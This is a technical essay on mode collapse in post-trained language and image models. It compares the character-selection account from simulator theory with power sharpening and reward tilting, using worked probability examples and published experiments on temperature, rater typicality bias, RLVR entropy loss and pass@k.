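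Power sharpening, here cubing the probabilities, and selecting the adviser leave almost the same total entropy, 0.93 and 1.00 bits respectively. An experimenter with a few dozen samples could easily fail to tell them apart by entropy. But power sharpening makes the parachute even more dominant, while selecting the adviser removes it.

The two accounts also predict different changes in variety between characters and variety within them. Selection removes all the variety between characters and slightly increases the variety within them, because the adviser is less predictable than the joker. Power sharpening reduces both kinds, but reduces variety within characters more.

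The reward gives nearly the same result as selection. It multiplies the adviser's weight by exp(4), about 55, and leaves the joker's unchanged, so after rescaling the adviser answers 97% of the time. The adviser's two suggestions earn the same reward, so they stay equally likely. We would need other prompts to determine whether training had selected a character or only rewarded two useful suggestions, because no realistic number of answers to this prompt would be enough.

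### How much an observation counts

We can weigh an observation by its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under one account divided by its probability under the other. If a large fall in entropy were about 90% likely under both accounts, the ratio would be 1, and observing the fall should not change our relative confidence in them.

Suppose instead that ten answers from the tuned model all come from the adviser. This outcome is certain under selection of the adviser. Under cubing, the adviser answers about 14% of the time, so the probability of ten in a row is about 4 in a billion. The observation therefore favours selection over this form of power sharpening by roughly 250 million to one. Under the reward of 4, the probability of ten in a row is 76%, so the observation favours selection by only 1.3 to one. Ruling out power sharpening therefore does not rule out the sharpening account.

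These figures also assume that the selection account predicted the adviser in advance. If it gave each character an equal chance of winning, the chance of ten adviser answers would fall to one half, which is less than under the reward. Selecting the joker would have left the parachute at 75% and the mother at 25%, and someone could have counted that as a success for selection too, so an account that accepts any winner gains little support from the result. Simulator theory gains more support if its proponents predict a helpful and harmless professional before anyone looks at the answers.

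### The characters need independent evidence

The mixture equation does not establish that characters exist, because anyone can split a probability distribution into components in many ways. In the interview example, we could assign the CV and the parachute to one speaker and the questions and the mother to another. The speakers would have weights of 0.65 and 0.35 respectively, and the base model's four probabilities would stay the same.

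How we split the model into characters determines where the variety appears to be. If each of the four answers has its own speaker, all 1.86 bits lie between characters, and any collapse looks like selection. If one speaker gives all four answers, the variety is all within that character, and no collapse looks like selection. *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* uses this freedom to choose the split. It notes that when a model is divided into any two components, its average behaviour is the weighted average of theirs, so one component behaves at least as well as the whole and the other no better. This is true whether the components are real personalities or were chosen for convenience.

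A test of the selection account therefore has to identify the characters without using the collapse that the account is meant to explain. Researchers could prompt the base model to play each character and record its answers, or have people label the speakers in a set of texts. They could also ask several questions in one conversation. If the adviser and the joker are real components, a serious first answer should usually be followed by a serious second one. Two serious answers would then occur about 40% of the time, compared with 16% if the answers were independent. Some dependence could arise without characters, because a model tends to continue in the style of the text so far. Still, answers to many questions limit the possible ways to divide the model's behavior into characters much more than answers to one question do.

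### Does selection predict collapse at all?

Selecting a character doesn't necessarily reduce variety. Suppose 1% of the base model's probability belonged to an improviser who gives all four interview answers equally often. Selecting this character would raise the entropy from about 1.86 bits to 2. If training picked a character at random according to the base weights, entropy would fall on average by the between-character part, I(S;Y). But training picks a character for being helpful, and a helpful character isn't necessarily repetitive.

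So the selection account predicts collapse only if we also assume that the Assistant tends to answer the same request in the same way. That is easy to accept for factual questions, since most competent professionals would give the same answer, but much less plausible for fiction. If a hundred people separately asked a helpful writer for a story, the writer would have no obvious reason to give them all the same plot. If the tuned model does this, either training has made the Assistant less varied than the character it started from, or something other than selection is contributing to the collapse.

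Some defenders of simulator theory accept that something else is at work. On their view, tuning first changes which characters are likely, making helpful assistants common. Training on rewards, low temperatures and sampling methods that cut off unlikely tokens then concentrate the resulting distribution around its typical values. Errors tend to be rare, and training penalises them, so the model learns to avoid rare behaviour in general. A simple way to write this combination is

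q(y|x) ∝ [Σₛ w′ₛ(x) pₛ(y|x)]^α, with α greater than 1

where w′ₛ is a character's weight after tuning and ∝ means "proportional to". Suppose tuning raises the adviser's weight from 0.4 to 0.9. The joker would still answer 10% of the time. With α = 3 the joker's share falls to 0.2%, so a moderate change of character looks like a nearly complete one.

The combined formula seems more realistic than either pure selection or pure power sharpening, but it weakens collapse as evidence for simulator theory. The characters help explain which answers the tuned model favours, and sharpening explains much of why it favours them so strongly. Sharpening also narrows the choice of character, so even a loss of variety between characters would not be due to selection alone.

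### Tests that could separate the accounts

Comparing how the model ranks answers before and after training helps distinguish the accounts when the rewarded character is not the base model's most likely one. If the base model's most likely answers remain the most likely, power sharpening explains this without further assumptions. Reward tilting is also possible in that case, because raters may prefer text that already had high probability under the base model. If the ranking changes, pure power sharpening is ruled out, but reward tilting, narrow-data imitation and selection remain possible.

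Raising the temperature is a related test. For one-word answers, sampling the cubed distribution at temperature 3 takes the cube root of every probability and restores the base model's distribution exactly. No temperature can restore the joker after complete selection, because a probability of zero stays at zero. After the reward of 4, temperature 3 flattens the distribution but leaves the adviser's answers the most likely, with the CV and the list of questions at about 39% each, the parachute at 13% and the mother at 9%.

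On tasks with no character to choose, selection loses its main way of causing collapse. If every speaker would report a fair die roll with the same probabilities, moving weight from one speaker to another changes nothing. Power sharpening is also limited here, because it can only enlarge existing differences and so leaves a perfectly even distribution unchanged. If 42 has a probability of 2% and the other hundred integers share the rest equally, cubing the probabilities and rescaling them raises 42 to just 8%. The strong preference for 97 that janus found in text-davinci-002 is therefore as hard to explain by pure power sharpening as by selection, since 97 was not the base model's favourite. The preference could come from rewards or examples that happened to favour 97, or from a side effect of training on other prompts.

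The selection account can make its most distinctive prediction about those other prompts. On this account, every tuning example is evidence about who the Assistant is. Suppose the adviser is twice as likely as the joker to give the answer in each of ten examples. Ten doublings turn odds of 3 to 2 against the adviser into odds of about 683 to 1 in favour. The Assistant should then answer as the adviser would, even on subjects that none of the examples mentioned, so its tone, tastes and willingness to joke should all change together.

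The derivation of reward tilting treats each prompt separately, so where there is no reward, the target is the base model. A real network uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one subject will affect others, but the formula doesn't predict how. A habit learned on the training prompts could easily explain a general increase in confidence, but much less easily a coordinated change toward what one recognisable kind of person would say. Marks and colleagues argue that selection explains several surprising results about how tuning generalises, and evidence of that kind is more relevant to this comparison than a fall in entropy. The evidence would still need to show more than a shared feature of style, such as formality, which could spread between prompts even if the model weren't simulating a character.

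Steerability tests also vary the prompt. Dierking and colleagues distinguish default collapse, in which a model concentrates on one perspective when the prompt doesn't specify any, from a loss of steerability, in which instructions to take another perspective become less effective. A model can have either without the other. Pure selection changes the characters' weights but leaves their habits intact, so a sufficiently strong prompt should still make the joker answer. If the adviser has a weight of 97% after tuning, a prompt that favours the joker by 1,000 to 1 makes the joker answer about 96% of the time. If tuning instead leaves the adviser favoured by 683 to 1, the same prompt makes the joker answer only 59% of the time. Selection can therefore explain why a model needs a stronger prompt, but it cannot be the whole explanation if no prompt works.

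The accounts also differ on how varied the joker's answers should be. Under pure selection, a joker brought back by the prompt should still choose the parachute 75% of the time and the mother 25%. Power sharpening would change this to 96% and 4%, so the model could still play the joker but would tell the same joke almost every time.

The table shows what each account predicts on its own. A mixture of the accounts could produce intermediate results on every row. A test provides useful evidence only if the researcher has identified the characters beforehand.

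| Test | Selection | Power sharpening | Reward tilting or narrow-data imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking of answers | Follows the chosen character's preferences | Same as in the base model | Follows the reward or the examples |
| Raising the temperature | Does not bring back the other characters | Restores the base model, exactly for one-word answers | Flattens the distribution but keeps the new ranking |
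| Tasks with no character to choose | Little or no collapse | Collapse where the base distribution is already uneven | Collapse where the reward or the examples favour some answers |
| Where variety disappears | Between characters | Between and within characters | Wherever rewards differ or the examples are uniform |
| Steerability | A strong enough prompt recovers another character with its usual variety | Other characters remain available but become more repetitive | Depends on whether training also affected prompts that ask for other characters |
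| Carry-over to unrelated prompts | Answers shift together toward one character | Each prompt's likeliest answers become likelier | No specific pattern predicted |

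## Is a collapsed model just the base model at a lower temperature?

When janus described mode collapse in 2022, some people asked whether it was just an effective decrease in temperature. If it were, the tuned model would rank possible answers in the same order as the base model, and raising the temperature would restore the lost variety. This hypothesis, power sharpening, is the easiest form of the sharpening account to refute, because anyone who can sample from both models can check these predictions.

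### Sharpening answers and sharpening tokens

A temperature setting acts on one token at a time, while power sharpening acts on whole answers. Karan and Du prove that the two differ by comparing how each computes the probability of a first word. Power sharpening raises the probability of every complete answer to a power, then adds up the results for answers that begin with that word. Low-temperature sampling adds up the original probabilities of those answers first, then raises the sum to the power.

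Suppose someone asks how to get to the station, and the base model can give only three answers. Each word in the table counts as one token, and the percentages are rounded.

| Answer | Base model | Whole answers squared | Temperature 0.5 | Whole answers squared, then temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By bus | 36% | 39% | 24% | 44% |
| On foot | 32% | 31% | 38% | 28% |
| On horseback | 32% | 31% | 38% | 28% |

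"By bus" is the most likely answer, but "On" is the more likely first word because two answers begin with it. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers favours "By bus", while a temperature of 0.5 favours "On" and makes "By bus" the least likely of the three answers. A low temperature can change the ranking of complete answers, which power sharpening never does. Raising the temperature to 2 doesn't undo the squaring either, as the last column shows.

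The two operations always give the same result for one-token answers, so a random integer is a good test of both. For longer answers, the difference depends on where the base model is uncertain. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo et al., 2026) reports that the power distribution departs from the base distribution mainly at a few decision points, where many next tokens are plausible. Elsewhere the base model is already almost certain, so sharpening changes little.

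### Raising the temperature

janus doubted that a higher temperature would help, and eventually tried it on text-davinci-002 with the question "Are bugs real?". *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that a temperature of 1.4 made little difference. At 1.9 the answers soon degenerated into word salad, but until a nonsensical token derailed them, they stayed close to the usual template about there being no universal answer.

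janus's explanation was that the gap between the top token and everything else was too large. Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose a model gives one token 99% of the probability, ten sensible alternatives share just under 1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.01%. At a temperature of 1.4, the top token still has about 91% and the nonsense about 3%. At 1.9, the nonsense has 51%, the top token 39% and the sensible alternatives only 10%. The nonsense gains so much because there are so many tokens of that kind, and a single one can spoil the rest of the answer.

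The word salad and the template together come close to refuting the temperature explanation, though the word salad alone would not. Suppose tuning had raised davinci's next-token probabilities to some fixed power. If the power were 1.9 or more, sampling at temperature 1.9 would give text at least as orderly as davinci's ordinary output. If the power were lower, the answers would be even more varied than davinci's, which already did not keep to the template. Neither case matches what janus saw. However, the result comes from a few samples on one prompt, and code-davinci-002 would have been the right base model for the comparison. The result is also weaker evidence against a fixed power applied to the probabilities of whole answers, because raising the token temperature would not undo that kind of sharpening.

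Raising the temperature can also do little to broaden the outputs of models that have had no preference training. In *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025) measured recall, which is how much of a reference distribution a model's outputs cover. On programming-contest problems, they estimated recall by how much success improved with a hundred attempts instead of one. As the temperature rose, recall increased little or not at all before falling. The same happened with a small Olmo model that they had trained on stories by ordinary prediction. Recall clearly rose at first only in a toy task, where a model wrote out multiplications of two-digit numbers, and it later dropped to zero.

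They attribute this to the fact that, at most points in a text, only a few tokens are acceptable. They estimate that in the programming problems, 90% of the probability falls on less than 0.1% of the vocabulary. Raising the temperature moves probability to all the tokens outside that small set. Changing the training objective worked better. One of their alternative objectives raised the story model's recall from 8.9% to 12.6% and left precision, the share of its outputs that were plausible, at about 81%.

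When a higher temperature fails to add useful variety, the cause may be unrelated to post-training. janus's trial is more informative than such a failure alone because the template persisted on a question that the base model answered in varied ways.

### Endings that survive editing

janus also edited text-davinci-002's answers partway through and let it continue. These trials used temperature 0, at which a model always takes its most likely next token. The original answer to a version of the bugs question concluded that each person must make up their own mind about whether bugs exist. janus changed a word in the first sentence, and the model adapted to the change, then returned to almost the same conclusion. janus next inserted the remark that some people believe in bugs "because they naively believe mere shadows to be substance". This time the final sentence was identical to the original,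 word for word.

After further edits, one answer did reach a different ending, saying that bugs are probably real, but the model still assigned high probability to its tokens. janus called the endings that the model kept returning to attractors, after the states a physical system returns to when disturbed, and reported none like them in the base model, even at low temperatures. If collapse were only a lower temperature, a base model at a low temperature should have the same attractors.

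It is hard to know how much weight to give that absence, because janus did not describe a systematic search, and the Conjecture team later found that at a low temperature, davinci's greentext also often ended with somebody leaving. The result is also limited because sampling at temperature 0 shows where the most likely path leads after each edit, but not how often the model would take another path under ordinary sampling.

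### Does tuning favour the base model's top answer?

Paul Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, conjectured after reading janus's post that tuning shifts probability onto the tokens that were already most likely under the base model. One reader thought this conjecture explained the random integers better than the idea that tuning narrows a model's conversational goals, because it is hard to name a goal for which 97 is the best random number.

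The integer example fits the conjecture poorly, because 97 was not the base model's most likely answer and no choice of temperature could have made it so. This result is the clearest evidence from 2022 against power sharpening. The conjecture could still describe a common tendency with exceptions, and later research on human raters gives a reason to expect such a tendency.

### Raters who prefer typical text

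Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, attribute much of mode collapse to typicality bias, the tendency of raters to favour familiar text. They draw on findings in psychology that people like what they have met before and more readily believe what is easy to read. To put this into the mathematics of reward training, they use the base model's log probability as a measure of how typical an answer is:

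r(x,y) = r_true(x,y) + α log p(y|x)

Here r_true is the answer's real usefulness, and α is the strength of the bias. The best model under the usual drift penalty is proportional to p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β). Substituting the biased reward turns exp(α log p/β) into p raised to the power α/β, so the result is

t(y|x) ∝ p(y|x)^(1 + α/β) exp(r_true(x,y)/β)

Any positive α gives an exponent above one. If α equals β, training squares the base model's probabilities. Among equally useful answers, the last factor is the same, so only the power changes their relative probabilities. If raters have no strong preference among five decent jokes about coffee, a slight liking for the familiar determines which joke the model tells. When answers differ in usefulness, the last factor can still change their ranking. Typicality bias therefore makes reward tilting look like power sharpening on the open-ended requests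 where users notice collapse.

To measure α, *Verbalized Sampling* uses HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. It compares 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, testing whether the answer with the higher probability under a base model also has the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α is 0.57 using Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 using GLM 4.5 Base, each with an uncertainty of about 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in relative typicality raises an answer's odds of having the higher helpfulness rating by 42% to 47%. The estimates of α fall to between 0.46 and 0.49 when the analysis includes all 28,283 pairs and adjusts for correctness.

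That is solid evidence that the bias exists in this dataset, although equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and the likelier answer may sometimes be better. The evidence from a broader check is weaker. Across five base models and four preference datasets, the base model assigned the higher probability to the preferred answer in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. This check did not match answers on quality, and GPT-4 made the judgements in one of the datasets.

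The measured α is not enough to predict the amount of sharpening. The derivation uses the log probability of a whole answer, but the researchers fitted α to the average per token. For a 200-token answer, a coefficient of 0.57 on the average is equivalent to about 0.003 on the total. If β is 0.1 on the same scale as the reward, the exponent is then 1.03, which is hardly any sharpening. If β is 0.001, the exponent is about 3.9, which is a lot. Using 0.57 without converting it would have given exponents of 6.7 and 571.

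Collecting more ratings would not remove the bias, because even a perfect estimate of what raters prefer would include their preference for typical text, as *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out. Its experiments on SFT show no built-in tendency to collapse, because the outputs could be less or more varied than the target, depending on the model and dataset. Typicality bias is therefore mainly an explanation for collapse in preference training, but it could have reached text-davinci-002 through the raters who chose which answers to imitate.

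Developers can also adjust the exponent during training. The KL penalty is a cross-entropy term, which keeps the tuned model close to the base model's likely answers, minus the tuned model's entropy. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) weights the two terms separately. With weight b on cross-entropy and a on entropy, the best model is proportional to p^(b/a) exp(r/a). Typicality bias changes the exponent on p to (b + α)/a, so setting a equal to b + α would cancel the sharpening. Slocum and colleagues report that their method resembles raising the temperature but achieves a better trade-off. We would expect this if the collapse comes partly from a power on whole answers and partly from differences in reward, since a token temperature reverses neither exactly.

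### Sampling from a sharpened base model

Karan and Du applied power sharpening to a base model without further training and compared the results with those of reinforcement learning. There are too many possible answers to list them all and raise each one's probability to a power, so they used a statistical sampling method called Markov chain Monte Carlo. Their program writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. It then keeps or discards the new version by comparing the probabilities the base model assigns to the two versions, raised to the chosen power, with a correction for how likely the rewriting step was to produce each one. After several rounds, it moves on to the next stretch of text.

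This nearly matched reinforcement learning on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, and did better on programming problems from HumanEval, without updating any weights. *Power-SMC* (2026) targets the same power distribution with a different and much faster sampler, and equals or beats the earlier method in 13 of 16 model-test combinations. Since two samplers give similar results, the benefit probably comes from the power distribution itself. Much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's accuracy on these tests could therefore come from concentrating on answers the base model already favours.

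The findings on diversity are less favourable to power sharpening. Karan and Du report that their sampler avoided the loss of diversity that reinforcement learning causes, and was much more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. If reinforcement learning had only raised the base model's probabilities to about the same power, the two methods should have lost about the same amount of diversity. So reinforcement learning either sharpens more strongly or also does something else. However, the measure counts successes over repeated attempts, not how many different correct solutions a model finds. The sampler also runs for a limited number of steps and only approximates the power distribution.

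Results on harder problems show that the most likely text is not always good. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested Karan and Du's method, with a power of 4, on Qwen3-4B-Base, a small base model, using problems from the AIME mathematics competition. On the 2025 problems, accuracy was 13.8%, compared with 9.6% for ordinary sampling and 13.3% for always taking the most likely next token. On the 2022 to 2024 problems, it was 10%, no better than ordinary sampling. The share of AIME responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%, and the share with no final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%. A repeated phrase can be very probable under a base model, so power sharpening promotes it, while a reward for correct answers would not.

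### Calibration

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it considers 70% likely to be right are correct. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., Anthropic, 2022) reported that RLHF had damaged a model's calibration and that a single change of temperature largely repaired it. This is the best early evidence for the temperature explanation, but it comes from questions answered with a single choice, where token temperature and power sharpening are the same operation.

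OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report includes plots in which the base model's confidence closely matches its accuracy, but the tuned model's does not. The plots don't show whether changing the tuned model's temperature would correct the mismatch.

Restored calibration is also weaker evidence than restored probabilities. Calibration compares average confidence with average accuracy over many questions, so a tuned model could be well calibrated after one adjustment and still rank the options differently from its base model on many of those questions. Kadavath and colleagues' result shows that one adjustment can correct overconfidence on questions with right answers. We can infer little from it about requests for a story, which have no right answer.

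### Why do different companies' models agree?

Separately developed models often collapse onto the same answers, and knowing why would make collapse easier to explain. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) studied more than seventy models using a hundred open-ended requests that resembled real users' queries. They sampled fifty answers to each request from each model and compared the answers' embeddings. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which come from different companies, used some of the same phrases in advertisements for a line of phone cases.

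Jiang and colleagues also tried a temperature of 2.0 with min-p sampling, which they set to discard any token less than a tenth as likely as the top token. More than 61% of the pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.8. This is weak evidence about whether temperature can restore variety, because the cut-off can remove the alternatives that a higher temperature makes more likely. In the invented example with a 99% token, each sensible alternative would be only about 3% as likely as that token at a temperature of 2, so min-p would discard them all and the model would give the usual token every time.

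The similarity scores need a better baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for answers to unrelated requests, which are naturally very low. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, and 20% to 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8. The pairs in *Artificial Hivemind* did so two to three times as often, so some effect remains. However, neither study has a matching set of human answers. If a hundred people also wrote mostly similar metaphors, part of the similarity between the models' answers would be normal.

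One example holds up fairly well against the criticism. When asked for a metaphor about time, the models in *Artificial Hivemind* mostly called it a river, and a smaller group called it a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues repeated the test on fifteen newer models and found that 80.5% of the answers used the river metaphor. They do not dispute that one metaphor dominates, but they do dispute that there are two main groups, since many rarer metaphors also appear. They also found that time was one of the least varied of twelve topics.

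Power sharpening can explain this without contact between companies. Suppose two base models, trained on much the same web text, both compare time to a river in 40% of their answers and to each of six other things in 10%. The chance that both use the river is 16%. Cubing the probabilities and renormalizing them raises the river to 91% in each model and the chance that both use it to 84%. Raters with similar tastes would have much the same effect.

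Shared tuning data is another possible cause. Jiang and colleagues suggest that developers may use common data sources or text generated by one another's models. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's stock story pattern, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. If several developers used those stories, their models would probably share the pattern.

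The selection account offers a third explanation, that companies all select much the same helpful assistant. This fits the models' shared tone well and could explain their similar advertising copy. It explains the river less well, since a helpful assistant could equally compare time to a train. Defenders of the account would need to show that this character uses the river metaphor more often than others do, for example by prompting base models to play it. If base models use the metaphor just as often when they play a pirate or a bored teenager, it comes from the shared training text. At present, convergence between companies is compatible with every account, so it does not favor a shared character.

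### Reward tilting would fail the same tests

There is good evidence that power sharpening doesn't fully explain mode collapse. The preference for 97 contradicts a pure sharpening explanation, and the temperature and attractor trials make one unlikely for at least one other prompt. Sharpening still seems to be part of the explanation, given the bias in raters' judgements and how much accuracy a base model gains from sharpening alone.

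Reward tilting, however, predicts the results that power sharpening cannot. It changes the ranking of answers in a way that no temperature reverses, and it produces attractors. Suppose the base model ends its answer to "Are bugs real?" by leaving the matter to the individual 5% of the time, and raters' approval multiplies the weight of this ending by 400. After training, the model ends that way about 95% of the time. If an edit to the answer lowers the base model's chance of reaching that ending to 2%, the tuned model still reaches it 89% of the time. A drastic edit that cuts the base model's chance to 0.1% lowers the tuned model's rate to 29%. janus saw a similar pattern, in which small edits did not change the conclusion but one answer eventually reached a different one.

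The selection account can also explain the pattern if tuning has selected a character who avoids taking sides and returns to that position after an interruption. But in the calculation with rewards, the pattern follows from just a preference for one kind of ending, without assuming a speaker. Evidence that collapse is more than a lower temperature therefore does not, by itself, favour selection over sharpening.

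## Does collapse happen where no character is being chosen?

Mode collapse also occurs in image generators and in language models that developers reward only for getting mathematics right. Choosing a character therefore can't be necessary for collapse, although it may still be part of what happens in chatbots. Collapse would favour the selection account if it occurred only in models that imitate people.

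### Image generators

In generative adversarial networks (GANs), the image generators from which janus borrowed the term "mode collapse", one network makes images and a second is trained to tell them from real photographs. The first is trained to make images that the second classifies as real, with no extra reward for variety, so it may end up making the same few convincing images over and over.

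Newer image models start from random noise and remove it step by step to make a picture that fits the user's prompt. Different noise gives a different picture. Developers can tune these models on a reward, much as they tune language models. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tuned two versions of the image model Stable Diffusion on PickScore, an automatic score that predicts which pictures people prefer. They measured variety with the Vendi score, which is roughly the number of distinct pictures in a set. The Vendi score fell from 79 to 37 for the older version and from 73 to 36 for the newer one. When they added a penalty for drifting from the original model, the scores were still only 44 and 39.

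The best model under this objective is again the reward-tilted one. Liu and colleagues add that training might lose even more variety than that, because the penalty acts only on pictures the model currently produces. Once the model stops making a certain kind of picture, training gives it no signal to bring that kind back.

The reward also influences which pictures a model still produces after tuning. In *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) tuned the image model FLUX on a preference score that favours smooth, glossy pictures. After tuning with either of two common methods, the model produced nearly identical faces for prompts that asked for different people, and kept to the same look when the prompt asked for black and white. One of these methods lowered a measure of how many artistic styles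 the model covers from 0.179 to 0.044. A third method raised it from 0.179 to 0.234 using the same preference score, so a biased reward does not always cause collapse.

Since pictures have makers, a simulator theorist could say that tuning selected the character of a commercial illustrator who likes a glossy style. That might explain the style, but it explains the similar faces less well, because an illustrator who follows instructions would draw different people when asked to.

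### Entropy loss in mathematical training

RLVR rewards correct answers, and nobody rates their tone. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained eleven open models from four families, with no penalty for drift. Entropy still fell sharply early in training in every run where they did nothing to prevent it. In the first 200 steps, about a twelfth of training, entropy fell by 73% and the models made 76% of their eventual performance gain.

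They fitted this relation to the results:

R = −a exp(H) + b

R is the score on test problems, H is the entropy of the model's next-token choices, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. H is in natural units, so exp(H) equals n when the model chooses among n equally likely tokens. Performance therefore rises in a straight line as the effective number of choices falls. When H reaches zero, only one choice is left and performance has reached its ceiling of b − a. With constants fitted to the first 36 steps, the equation predicted performance over the next 200 with an error of about 1%.

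Cui and colleagues also showed mathematically why entropy falls. In this kind of training, each token's probability changes according to its advantage, which is how much better it did than the model's average. Entropy falls when high-advantage tokens are mostly ones to which the model already gave high probability, and rises when they are mostly unlikely ones.

For example, a choice between two tokens with probabilities of 80% and 20% has an entropy of 0.72 bits. If an update multiplies the likelier token's odds by 1.65, its probability rises to 87% and the entropy falls to 0.56 bits. If the update instead multiplies the other token's odds by 1.65, the likelier token's probability falls to 71% and the entropy rises to 0.87 bits. A reasonably competent model is right more often when it is confident, so the first kind of update is more common. This matches the measurements, in which the relevant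 covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

Better performance does not always require lower entropy, because the relation between the two changes when training limits the updates that reduce entropy most. In verl's *Recipe* (2025), a guide to running their code, Cui and colleagues report that one method of doing this kept entropy more than ten times higher than in the ordinary run, once entropy in the ordinary run had levelled off. Average scores across seven mathematics tests also rose, from 38.6 to 40.6 for a smaller model and from 45.8 to 52.2 for a larger one. Even without such methods, the Olmo 3 models that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning kept 93% of their variety.

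Models can also become overconfident about text other than their answers. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that training made models less uncertain about the text of the prompts, especially prompts similar to the training problems. The models that lost the most entropy were also the worst calibrated.

The reward in these experiments depends on whether the answer is correct. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) instead uses the negative of the model's average next-token entropy, which rewards the model for being more certain whether or not its answer is correct. Reasoning still improved. This is the purest case of sharpening by reward, because the reward contains no information about who might be speaking or what people like.

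Entropy can fall without training selecting a character. Cui and colleagues' derivation applies to any set of tokens with probabilities and advantages, and GX-Chen and colleagues' model collapsed when it only had to choose between 1 and 2. A simulator theorist could still describe the mathematical results as selection, because the training text contains solutions by both careful mathematicians and careless students, and rewarding correct answers may well favour the mathematicians.

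### When the base model solves more problems

Entropy measures how uncertain a model is, but not whether it has lost anything useful. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested for such a loss using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. The RLVR models did better than their base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts.

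A model can become more accurate on a single attempt while solving fewer problems overall. For example, a base model that solves each of ten problems 5% of the time will almost certainly solve all ten if it gets 128 attempts at each. If training raises eight of the success rates to 60% and lowers the other two to zero, average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 5% to 48%, but the model can now solve only eight problems.

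The real results were similar. After training, more problems had a success rate near 100%, and more had a success rate of zero. In one training run, accuracy on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts steadily fell. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems it solved on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had valid reasoning.

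They then raised the tuned model's temperature until the entropy of its output matched the base model's. The tuned model solved slightly more problems than before, but still fewer than the base model. Like janus's trials on text-davinci-002, this suggests that training did more than lower the temperature.

Yue and colleagues also found that the tuned model's solutions were among those the base model was already most likely to write, as power sharpening predicts. But this result comes from only sixteen answers to each of two problems. Correct solutions may also tend to be more probable than wrong ones under the base model, in which case rewarding correctness would have the same effect.

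Yue and colleagues concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve, but found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's solutions, can exceed that limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) refines this conclusion. Its method finds problems at the edge of a model's ability, provides a teacher's guidance on them, and then applies reinforcement learning. For base models from the Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek families, the success rate rose both with 1 attempt per problem and with 256. Reinforcement learning can therefore help expand what a model can solve when combined with a teacher's guidance. But the new ways of reasoning came from the teacher, so the result doesn't contradict what Yue and colleagues found about reward training alone.

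### A model with known sources

Nobody outside a few companies knows exactly what text most base models learned from, which makes it hard to tell which parts of the mixture survive tuning. Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided the problem by training small models from scratch on text they had chosen. The models had 150 million or 1 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. Most of them learned from general mathematical documents and from some combination of three sets of worked problems, each with a recognisable format:

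- TinyGSM has solutions written by GPT-3.5 as Python functions, always with the same function name. I will call this the function format.
- OpenMathInstruct1 has code by the Mixtral model, set between special tags. This is the tagged-code format.
- OpenMathInstruct2 has ordinary prose by a large Llama model. This is the prose format.

Zhao and colleagues then tuned the models on GSM8K problems, giving a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They mainly used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They measured how often the models used each format by searching the answers for the function name and the tags, and counted answers with neither as prose.

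| Parameters | Marked datasets | Before tuning | Winning format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | All three | Function format the most accurate | Function |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 four times over | 28% function, 62% tagged code | Function |
| 150 million | TinyGSM, and OpenMathInstruct1 eight times over | Similar shares, function format more accurate | Tagged code |
| 1 billion | All three | Prose the least common, function format more accurate | Prose |

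In the first run, the model began using only the function format within one epoch, a single pass through the training problems. Accuracy rose most during that period. By the end of training, the model solved slightly fewer problems within 64 attempts than it had earlier.

In the second run, training clearly overturned the base model's preference, since the function format started with less than half its rival's share and still won. The third run was a failure, in which the less accurate format won and the tuned model did worse than in the second run. The larger model converged on a format that was initially both uncommon and less accurate. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it had more capacity to learn to answer correctly in prose, so its accuracy before tuning may have been a poor guide to which format would earn the most reward.

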